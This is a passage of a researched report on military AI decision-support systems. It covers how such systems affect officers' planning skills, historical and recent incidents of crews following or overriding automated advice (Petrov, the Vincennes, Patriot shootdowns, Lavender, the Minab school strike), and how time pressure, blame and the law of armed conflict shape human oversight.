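ShadowBox, a method that Klein helped develop, focuses on feedback. In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016), experts work through a scenario, rank the possible actions and explain their reasons. Trainees do the same and compare their answers with the experts'. According to ShadowBox's *Case Studies*, Marines who had three hours of training did 28 percent better than a group that worked through the same material without the experts' feedback. The comparison is useful because both groups practised, but the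 figure comes from the company that sells the training. The exercises taught Marines when to act as a "Good Stranger", which is quite different from planning an operation.

The Army Research Institute tested a classroom method on a task much closer to planning. Pleban, Vaughn and colleagues (2011), in *Training Platoon Leader Adaptive Thinking Skills in a Classroom Setting*, studied 42 lieutenants who had just finished the infantry's basic officer course. Each wrote a platoon order for securing a mosque, revised it twice as new orders changed the mission, and then answered planning questions about a very different task, securing a market. Between the two revisions, 32 of the lieutenants also attended a lecture on how the changes affected their plans. The other ten did not.

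The lecture made no significant difference to the experts' ratings of the plans. In both groups, at least 90 percent of the ratings stayed the same from the first revision to the second. But the study was small, the researchers did not assign the lieutenants at random, and only 23 of the 32 who had the lecture completed enough work for the full analysis. Both groups practised planning, so the result shows only that one lecture added little to a day of practice. Pleban and colleagues blame the short time available and recommend giving students feedback sooner.

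### Two students and four AI agents

If software lets a much smaller staff do the work, fewer officers will get to practise planning. A 2026 exercise at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College shows how large the reduction could be. Fourteen students analysed a mission largely by hand while two others did it with AI agents, according to *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by an instructor and a student at the college.

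The pair built the agents on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent read the orders and doctrine and listed tasks, risks and available forces, while another analysed the enemy and the terrain. A third combined their work into problem and mission statements, and a fourth prepared the briefing. The 14 students took about five hours, or 70 staff hours. The pair took two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, or four staff hours.

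The article rates the AI team's briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the other staff's, or 90 percent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match, so the scale could not show whether the AI briefing was better overall. The article says the AI briefing had clearer mission and problem statements but lacked some elements, such as risk assessments. The exercise was a single run of one planning step, with models that newer ones have since surpassed. Neither team went on to develop courses of action, so the exercise did not test whether the pair could have found a better plan than the software's.

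A smaller staff has fewer people who might think of an alternative. If each of 14 planners has a 10 percent chance of thinking of the mill crossing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 77%.

With two planners, the chance is 19 percent. Each of the two would need a 52 percent chance to match the larger staff. Real planners influence one another and some will be too busy with other work to suggest anything, so the true difference may be smaller. Software could make up some of the difference by proposing ideas, but not ideas that depend on a patrol report nobody has entered.

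The article counts it as a success that the intelligence agent filled a gap in expertise, but a pair without that expertise would also find its work harder to check. The third agent also proposed the criteria for comparing courses of action. A pair who accepted them without much thought would have let the software influence their choice before any plans existed.

Future senior planners learn on the job as junior officers. When 14 officers analyse a mission, a new captain can watch an experienced major reject a weak assumption and learn why. If two officers do the work, the other 12 need to get that experience elsewhere. The article argues that AI could improve people's skills by freeing them from routine work for harder problems. That could happen if, for example, the 12 formed a second planning team, but the exercise did not measure anyone's skill afterwards.

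### Does using AI make people worse without it?

The most discussed evidence from experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 19 doctors at several centres. Before the centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4 percent.

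The drop may not reflect a loss of skill. Critics noted that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. The average number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found no improvement in detection with this type of AI, which makes it less clear why doctors would depend on it. Even if the loss is real, spotting a growth on a screen is more like checking a target nomination than writing a plan.

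Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people with AI help solved more of the first 12 fraction problems than people without it. After losing the AI, they solved 57 percent of the remaining problems, a smaller share than the other group, and skipped more. Some people who were bad at fractions may have used the AI to pass the entry test, which would have made the AI group look worse, so the researchers ran a second experiment to deal with this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this research, reports lower persistence and poorer unaided performance in mathematics and reading.

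The loss of persistence could matter for planning. Several of the storm pilots abandoned their own route as soon as they found a flaw in it and went back to the computer's. An officer who is used to quick answers may be even less willing to repair a rough plan. But giving up on a fraction problem minutes after losing an assistant is very different from losing a professional skill over several years.

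Officers who are still learning to plan may have more in common with students and programmers. *Epistemic Transfer* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better on mathematics practice but worse on later unaided work than students who had practised without it. In another experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. These results suggest that a lieutenant who leaves planning to software from the start may never learn the skill.

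Other results are more encouraging. A version of the mathematics tutor that guided students more carefully avoided most of the harm. *Epistemic Transfer* also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time without any detectable loss of skill later. How people use the help seems to matter, but its effect is hard to isolate when they choose how to use it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder.

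None of these studies tested military planning, where infrequent practice may make skills easier to lose. A doctor sees patients every week, but a staff officer may plan a large operation only a few times a year, mostly in exercises. If officers use AI in all of those exercises, they could lose nearly all their practice at planning unaided.

### Practising without the software's answer

The simplest remedy is to restore the practice that the software has replaced, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) recommends for doctors in training. A military staff could hold regular exercises with the system switched off, which the captains at Fort Polk also advise. *AI as Teammate* notes that lost skill shows up when people do worse on tests they used to pass. They must take these tests without AI, because a good machine-written plan could hide the decline.

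A full exercise takes many hours of staff time. At the Staff College's pace, one mission analysis by hand takes 70, before anyone has developed a course of action. Tactical decision games could fill the gaps between exercises, because an officer can play one alone or with a few colleagues. They give officers practice in thinking of a plan, but not in coordinating a large staff.

Staffs could also plan by hand before looking at the software's options. The experiments on answering first do not show that this would preserve planning skill, because they measured only people's final answers. The guided mathematics tutor is closer to a tested remedy, but its users were school students. Klein's account suggests a quicker version for a staff short of time, in which an experienced commander sketches one idea and the staff tests it before opening the option list.

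The software's options could then serve as feedback, much as ShadowBox uses experts' answers. Officers would explain why their plans differed from the recommendation, and an instructor would judge which reasons were sound. Without an instructor, officers might treat every difference as their own mistake and learn to copy the software's planning, including its errors.

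## What happened when crews and staffs followed or overrode their systems?

In five real incidents, crews and staffs had to decide whether to believe their systems when lives were at stake, as they rarely are in experiments on advice. A Soviet officer rejected a false warning, the crew of an American warship misread correct data, and Patriot crews acted on wrong classifications. In the two recent cases, Israel's bombing of Gaza and the American strike on a school in Iran, how far anyone followed an algorithm is still disputed. All five concerned whether something was a threat or a target, so they are better evidence about target nominations than about recommended courses of action.

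### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He could not launch anything himself, but they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

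Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing, but missiles would not have come within its range for several more minutes, so he had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He described his decision afterward as at best a "50-50" guess.

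A hypothetical calculation shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose that on any given night, an American attack and a false alarm showing five missiles each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If every attack would set off the same alarm, the alarm would be about as likely to be real as false. But if only one attack in 100 would begin with just five missiles, the chance that the alarm was real would fall to about 1 percent.

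Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. The incident became public only in the 1990s, and much of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, when he already knew he had been right.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

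On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board, according to ADST (2014), an American diplomatic history association.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described the flight very differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his account with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry.

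| | Crowe's first account | The inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside it |

The crew also recalled seeing a Mode II identification code, which only military aircraft use, but Snopes reports that every console showed Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share. The crew called the aircraft seven times on emergency frequencies and took the lack of reply as a sign of hostility. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner would have been most likely to answer.

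Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also fighting the gunboats, and he had reason to fear waiting too long. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American warship in the Gulf, the USS Stark.

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the downing. When the findings leaked, Time reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors rather than the machines, because the sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Rogers.

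The operators' mistakes cannot be neatly separated from the design of their equipment. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings during combat. After the inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He and Crowe said the mistakes did not come from negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

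Aegis had not recommended holding fire, so the crew did not knowingly overrule it. They acted against correct data while believing the data supported their decision. Greater freedom to depart from the system would not have helped, because the crew would first have had to notice the disagreement.

### Patriot crews and allied aircraft

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. On 23 March, a battery's system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, and the crew could not check the classification with the wider air-defence network because they had no link to it. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen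 aboard.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew operating the system were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats and not on false alarms or the particular threats in Iraq. The inquiry also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

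In the second shootdown, on 2 April, a Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American Navy pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, recounts the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, units had kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. When the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready in case she needed them. But the system was in auto-fire mode and launched without a further order. She had not decided to follow the recommendation to fire, and may not have realised that she needed to stop the launch.

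Fox News reported that between the two shootdowns, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot responded by bombing a radar. So the pilot also mistook a friendly system for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews used a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, when a crew might have no time to examine each track, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board also criticised poor equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and, as SpaceNews reports, the inability to combine Patriot data with data from other sensors.

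These problems had already appeared in exercises. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called them "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that they had never been robustly fixed. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. The Army later changed the system and its crew training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the follow-up, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews still needed deeper practice in judging air situations, beyond routine console drills.

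Giving operators more control makes sense only if they have the information and training to judge the system's recommendations. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 already had the final decision, but they had almost no independent information and little practice at recognising false alarms.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used at least two AI systems to help find targets in Gaza. One, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures. The other, Lavender, concerns people, and its role is much more disputed.

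The main account of Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine's *"Lavender"* (2024). They told him that the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army approved wide use of the lists after a manual check of several hundred names found about 90 percent of them correct.

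One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Sources said the main check was to confirm that the target was a man. This could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. If the 90 percent figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

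Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 staff hours, while spending an hour on each would take 37,000, or about a month for 100 analysts working 12 hours a day. The short checks therefore saved a lot of staff time, but these figures do not measure how many names led to attacks.

The army disputed this account. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army had been more open about the Gospel, saying in 2023 that it gave an analyst a recommendation and that the aim was for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely.

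In a later report, The Washington Post's *Israel built an "AI factory" for war* (2024), an unnamed Israeli intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on any recommendation from the army's data-processing systems. The army told the newspaper that the tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The official's account contradicts the claim that people added nothing, but it does not show how long officers spent on each recommendation, because an officer can sign off in 20 seconds or after a day of checking.

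It is unknown how often analysts followed or rejected Lavender's output, or whether practice was the same across units. Abraham's sources described following it routinely, while the army denies that the system recommended people for attack. No published record of individual strikes shows what the system indicated, what the analyst checked and why a commander approved the attack.

### The strike on the school in Minab

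On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, reported at least 157 deaths, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Footage and fragments pointed to Tomahawk missiles, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to use them.

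The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026). Gizmodo, citing the newspaper's coverage, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a target and passed the information to Central Command.

At least one analyst on the American side had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. This account comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The officials listed over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing failures, so Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence.

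#### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Senior commanders approved strikes in Iran despite database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to sources in a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian television station. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Harici, a Turkish news outlet, adds that the warnings were automated and that a senior officer had to approve a target before it could join the strike list.

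If these reports are right, the best-documented departure from automated advice at Minab was the failure to recheck the target, as the software had correctly advised. The commanders may have followed one part of their software while overriding another. The warning did not identify the building as a school, and if many old targets carried the same message, it gave officers little help in telling which were dangerous to strike.

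Checking every target that carried a warning might still have been feasible. If 400 of the first 1,000 targets carried one and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each with recent images, the work would have taken about 67 staff hours, or less than three and a half hours for a team of 20. Nobody has published the real number of warnings or how long a proper check would have taken.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long each reviewer had, because many people worked in parallel and much of the preparation came earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that people normally review a fixed target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images if something looks wrong. His sources did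 not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison at Minab.

*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm, whose members might have raised doubts, had also shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-protection work.

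#### What Maven did is still disputed

Early reports mostly cleared the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built and maintained the target list over many years, and he argued that AI could have caught the mistake by comparing images or searching the internet.

In September, Bloomberg described a larger role for AI. Its sources said staff had used Maven to cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command personnel had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the problem at Minab. This resembles automation bias, but it is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different database or reached different people.

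EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) goes further, citing Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. That could still fit the earlier reports, since Maven might have recommended a site that people had put on the list years before. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied heavily on Maven's recommendation.

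Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. The company evidently saw a use for such checks, but the update does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned. If Maven was not designed to catch old intelligence, the error was that people expected it to do so.

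Air Force Times cites older Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures do not resolve the matter either, because the problem at Minab was an old record of what a known building was used for, not a failure to spot a building in an image.

Similar mistakes have happened without anyone blaming AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Better software alone would not fix bad records or a rushed review.

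The official findings remain incomplete. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the Iran school strike. An outside officer submitted a first version of the full report in April, but Central Command kept it, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN story that Egypt Independent republished. Lawmakers called for its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

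It is unknown whether an officer approved the school as a target because an algorithm recommended it, whether Maven only displayed an existing target, or whether the officer would have approved the school without Maven.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Information that could have exposed the error | Time to decide | Alternative to acting on the threat or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Too few missiles for a first strike; later, empty radar screens | Minutes | Report a false alarm |
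| Vincennes | Correct altitude and identification data on the ship's consoles | Less than four minutes | Hold fire and keep calling, at some risk to the ship |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Very little at the battery; a change in flight path if the crew had waited | About one minute | Hold fire briefly, at some risk to the battery |
| Lavender | Other intelligence about the person | Reportedly about 20 seconds of checking | Investigate further or do not attack |
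| Minab | Satellite images, public information and an analyst's note | Normally a review 24 to 48 hours before | Postpone the strike and check |

Independent information helped only when the person deciding received and understood it. Petrov could use his knowledge of what a real attack should look like. The Vincennes crew had the right numbers but misread them, and the analyst's note about Minab was in a database that the targeting staff did not see.

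The source of the time pressure also varied. Petrov and the air-defence crews had to decide before a possible missile or aircraft arrived. In the school case, commanders had set the pace, so they could have slowed it. The school was a fixed building, and waiting a day would not have exposed a ship or a battery to attack. Some people on Lavender's lists might have moved, but that does not explain a 20-second check for all of them.

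The effect of experience is harder to assess. Petrov was an engineer who knew the Soviet satellite system's weaknesses, which probably helped. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it had not prepared them for this kind of false alarm. Knowing how a particular system fails seems to be the useful kind of experience, as the research on training also suggests. However, two cases are too few to establish this.

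In all five cases the alternative was to wait, check or do nothing. Nobody had to devise a new operation, as a planning staff would if it rejected every recommended course of action. Waiting can still be the wrong choice. A delay would have saved the airliner approaching the Vincennes, but if the aircraft had been an F-14, the same delay could have led to the loss of the ship.

### Why incidents cannot give rates

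The Patriot's friendly-fire rate in the 2003 campaign depends heavily on what it is measured against. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 objects they brought down, or 18 percent.

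Neither figure measures how often crews followed wrong classifications. Suppose one force's crews receive 100 wrong classifications, reject 99 and fire on one, while another force's crews receive only one and fire on it. Each force has one shootdown for investigators to study, but the first force's crews followed wrong classifications 1 percent of the time and the second's did so every time.

Most of the decisions needed to calculate a rate leave no public trace. When an operator correctly accepts a target or rejects a bad one, there is usually no inquiry. Petrov's decision, perhaps the most famous override in history, stayed secret for years. Wrongly rejecting a good recommendation can also go unnoticed. If an officer spares a launcher and it later fires, it may look like one that nobody had found.

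Inquiries also start from the outcome. After Minab, reporters learned that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. To judge how useful those warnings were, investigators would need to know how many other targets had them and how many of those targets were still valid.

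## How do time limits, law and blame affect the freedom to depart?

An operator with the skill and tools to build a better plan may still follow the software's recommendation. The deadline may leave no time for anything else, and the operator's career may suffer more if their own plan fails than if the recommended one does. Laws and policies mostly protect the operator's right to refuse a recommendation, rather than the chance to replace it with another plan.

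### Minutes to plan, seconds to approve

In the Air Force's DASH experiments, people took 16 to 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while approving one can take a single click. A team that receives many recommendations therefore has time to replace only a few of them.

Suppose five reviewers each spend eight hours a day on a system's recommendations, a total of 2,400 minutes. They look at every recommendation for at least two minutes, and making a plan of their own takes 20 minutes.

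| Recommendations a day | Average time available for each | Most that the team could replace with its own plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 hours | All 10 |
| 100 | 24 minutes | All 100 |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 20 |

At 1,000 recommendations a day, the two-minute reviews use 2,000 minutes and leave time for 20 new plans. If the software were as accurate as the best tool in DASH-3, about 30 of the 1,000 would be wrong. A team that spotted every error would still have no time to replace ten of them. It could reject those ten, but those missions would then have no plan. As the volume grows, operators have to rely more on refusals and small edits, however good their planning tools are.

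At the 20 seconds per target that one officer reported for Israel's Lavender system, the same five people could approve 7,200 recommendations a day.

A deadline can also leave an officer with fewer options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a hypothetical target that is preparing to move. The analyst asks the software for new strike options that use only the aircraft and weapons already in place, and the available munition has a larger blast radius than the one first proposed. An officer who would prefer the smaller weapon has to weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

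Some of this pressure comes from policy. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) includes a project to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual American defence bill, the strategy also declares that "speed wins". That phrase refers to how fast the department adopts AI, not how long an officer should study a target. But if new tools produce more recommendations and the number of reviewers stays the same, each recommendation gets less attention.

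Teams can spend more time on some recommendations than on others. The five reviewers could give 900 routine recommendations one minute each and spend 15 minutes on each of the other 100. This uses the same 2,400 minutes, but it helps only if the team can tell which 100 are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if wrong.

### Blame for departing and blame for following

When a decision goes wrong, an officer who overrode the software has to explain why they trusted their own judgment over its recommendation, while one who followed it can point out that the system had passed its tests and that most colleagues would have done the same.

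Suppose that a recommended plan has a 30 percent chance of failing and the officer's own plan has a 15 percent chance. If the officer would receive three times as much blame for the failure of their own plan, the expected blame is

Following: 0.30 × 1 = 0.30
Departing: 0.15 × 3 = 0.45

An officer who cared only about avoiding blame would follow the recommendation, even though it is twice as likely to fail as the officer's own plan. With these penalties, departing would carry less risk of blame for the officer only if the officer's plan were less than a third as likely to fail as the software's.

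Blame can also push officers the other way, toward departing. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators may ask why somebody approved it without checking, and officials involved in the Minab inquiry reportedly listed over-reliance on AI among the failures. If an officer would get three times as much blame for a failure after following the AI as for one after departing from it, they might replace a recommendation that has a 10 percent chance of failing with a plan that has a 20 percent chance. Their expected blame would fall from 0.30 to 0.20, while the mission's risk of failure would double. In both examples, blame changes only the officer's threshold for departing.

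Experiments outside the armed forces give some support to both arguments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not similarly reduce the doctor's judged liability. An officer might likewise feel safest when the software recommends what doctrine already suggests.

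But people may not put much of the blame on software when a person was supposed to catch its mistakes. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both had made an error, participants put less blame on the machine. An officer who approves a wrong target without checking is in a similar position, since both the officer and the software have erred.

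Neither experiment involved soldiers, and a military board may judge an officer differently than the public would. A board knows what orders and how much time the officer had. It may also find fault with an officer whose departure was correct, as Petrov's superiors did when they reprimanded him for his log-keeping.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. This would make it harder for everyone involved to blame the software or one another. It should work best if that person has to answer for the quality of the decision whether they followed the AI or departed from it. This kind of accountability reduced errors in Skitka and Mosier's experiments. If officers have to answer only for departures, naming one of them will give that person more reason to follow the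 AI's recommendation.

### Orders to trust and orders to check

A commander can partly settle in advance when operators should depart from a system's recommendations by issuing a standing order. "Follow the system unless you have a specific reason not to" sets a high threshold, which suits an accurate system. If the system makes many errors, or nobody has tested it in the conditions at hand, a lower threshold is more suitable, such as "Treat every output as wrong until you have checked it."

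An order to check targets has little effect if staff have no time to follow it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. With 1,000 targets and three stages, the five reviewers in the earlier example would have 48 seconds for each review. They would have to either fall behind or sign without checking, in which case their signatures would be misleading evidence of careful review.

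Rules about who may approve a strike can also favour the software's answer. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which the United States and some of its allies have used. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cutoff, a commander may be able to authorise the strike without asking a higher headquarters.

If the cutoff is five and the software expects four deaths, a commander who accepts the estimate can approve the strike at once. A commander who suspects the true figure is eight has to send the decision up the chain of command, which takes time and means disputing a precise-looking estimate. Dorsey, a legal scholar, warns that commanders may anchor on the software's estimate even after new information suggests a different figure. The cutoff determines only who can approve a strike, so the commander still has to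 judge whether each strike is legal.

An order that varies with the conditions would be more useful than one to trust or distrust the system in general. For example, staff could follow weapon recommendations in clear weather but check the sensors when cloud is thick, or compare any target record more than a year old with recent images. Somebody would have to update the order after each new software version. There is little evidence so far on how planning staffs respond to any of these orders.

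### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, sets out the main legal duties of people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state.

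"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An army does not have to spend a day studying a rocket launcher that is about to fire, but it may have to spend that long on a building that will still be there tomorrow.

Lawyers assess a commander's judgment about excessive harm by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. Dorsey describes this person as trained, competent and acting in similar conditions. The commander must make a good-faith assessment from the information known at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. A commander who makes no effort to check a target could breach the duty to verify even if the target turns out to be military.

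#### Following without checking

The argument that blindly following AI recommendations breaks the law starts from the fact that these duties belong to people. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that operators cannot comply if they cannot see when the software's conclusions are unreliable. Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) draws on the reported Israeli cases to argue that such systems can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

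In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl gives the example of software that identifies threats by the way people walk. It might flag a disabled civilian whose movements were missing from its training data. If the result matches what the officer already expected, the officer may not question it.

Commanders have always relied on reports they could not check. The law requires what is feasible, and it doesn't require the person who approves an attack to repeat every step of the analysis. If tests show that software recognises a type of vehicle better than analysts do, relying on the software could be the more careful choice.

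A commander who has good test results for the same kind of target in the same conditions has a reason to rely on the software. Human Rights Watch says armed forces are adopting these systems faster than they can test them, so many commanders may not have such results. Good average results would not excuse a commander who skipped a quick, available check that could have exposed a mistake in the case at hand.

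#### Ignoring reliable advice

Ignoring the software could also be a breach. If it warns that a target record is out of date and there is time to look again, the duty to do "everything feasible" would seem to include looking. The reported warnings about old intelligence in Iran raise this question. If the software finds a smaller warhead that would destroy the target with less danger to civilians, an officer who chooses the larger one needs a good reason. Dorsey acknowledges that AI can help prevent legal violations, which weakens any argument that a careful commander should leave it switched off.

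But these rules don't oblige a commander to obey software, and the legal risk of departing from a recommendation depends on whether the officer holds fire or attacks. An officer who holds fire when the system recommends a strike may have disobeyed an order or endangered other troops, but has not broken Article 57, which requires precautions in attack. If the officer strikes despite a recommendation to hold fire, he or she needs evidence that the warning was wrong.

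Time pressure is the most disputed excuse. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot choose a method that leaves too little time to verify targets and then use the lack of time as its defence. This argument is persuasive when the attacker sets the pace and the target is a fixed building, but less so when an enemy missile is on its way, because the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for tighter limits on military AI, and other lawyers may give more weight to the military value of speed.

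These duties govern attacks, so they do little to improve plans in general. A brigade commander who accepts a poor route and loses the battle has not broken any of them if the plan took proper care of civilians.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues explain that a person can exercise this judgment without manual control, by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

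Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its use in operations. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days.

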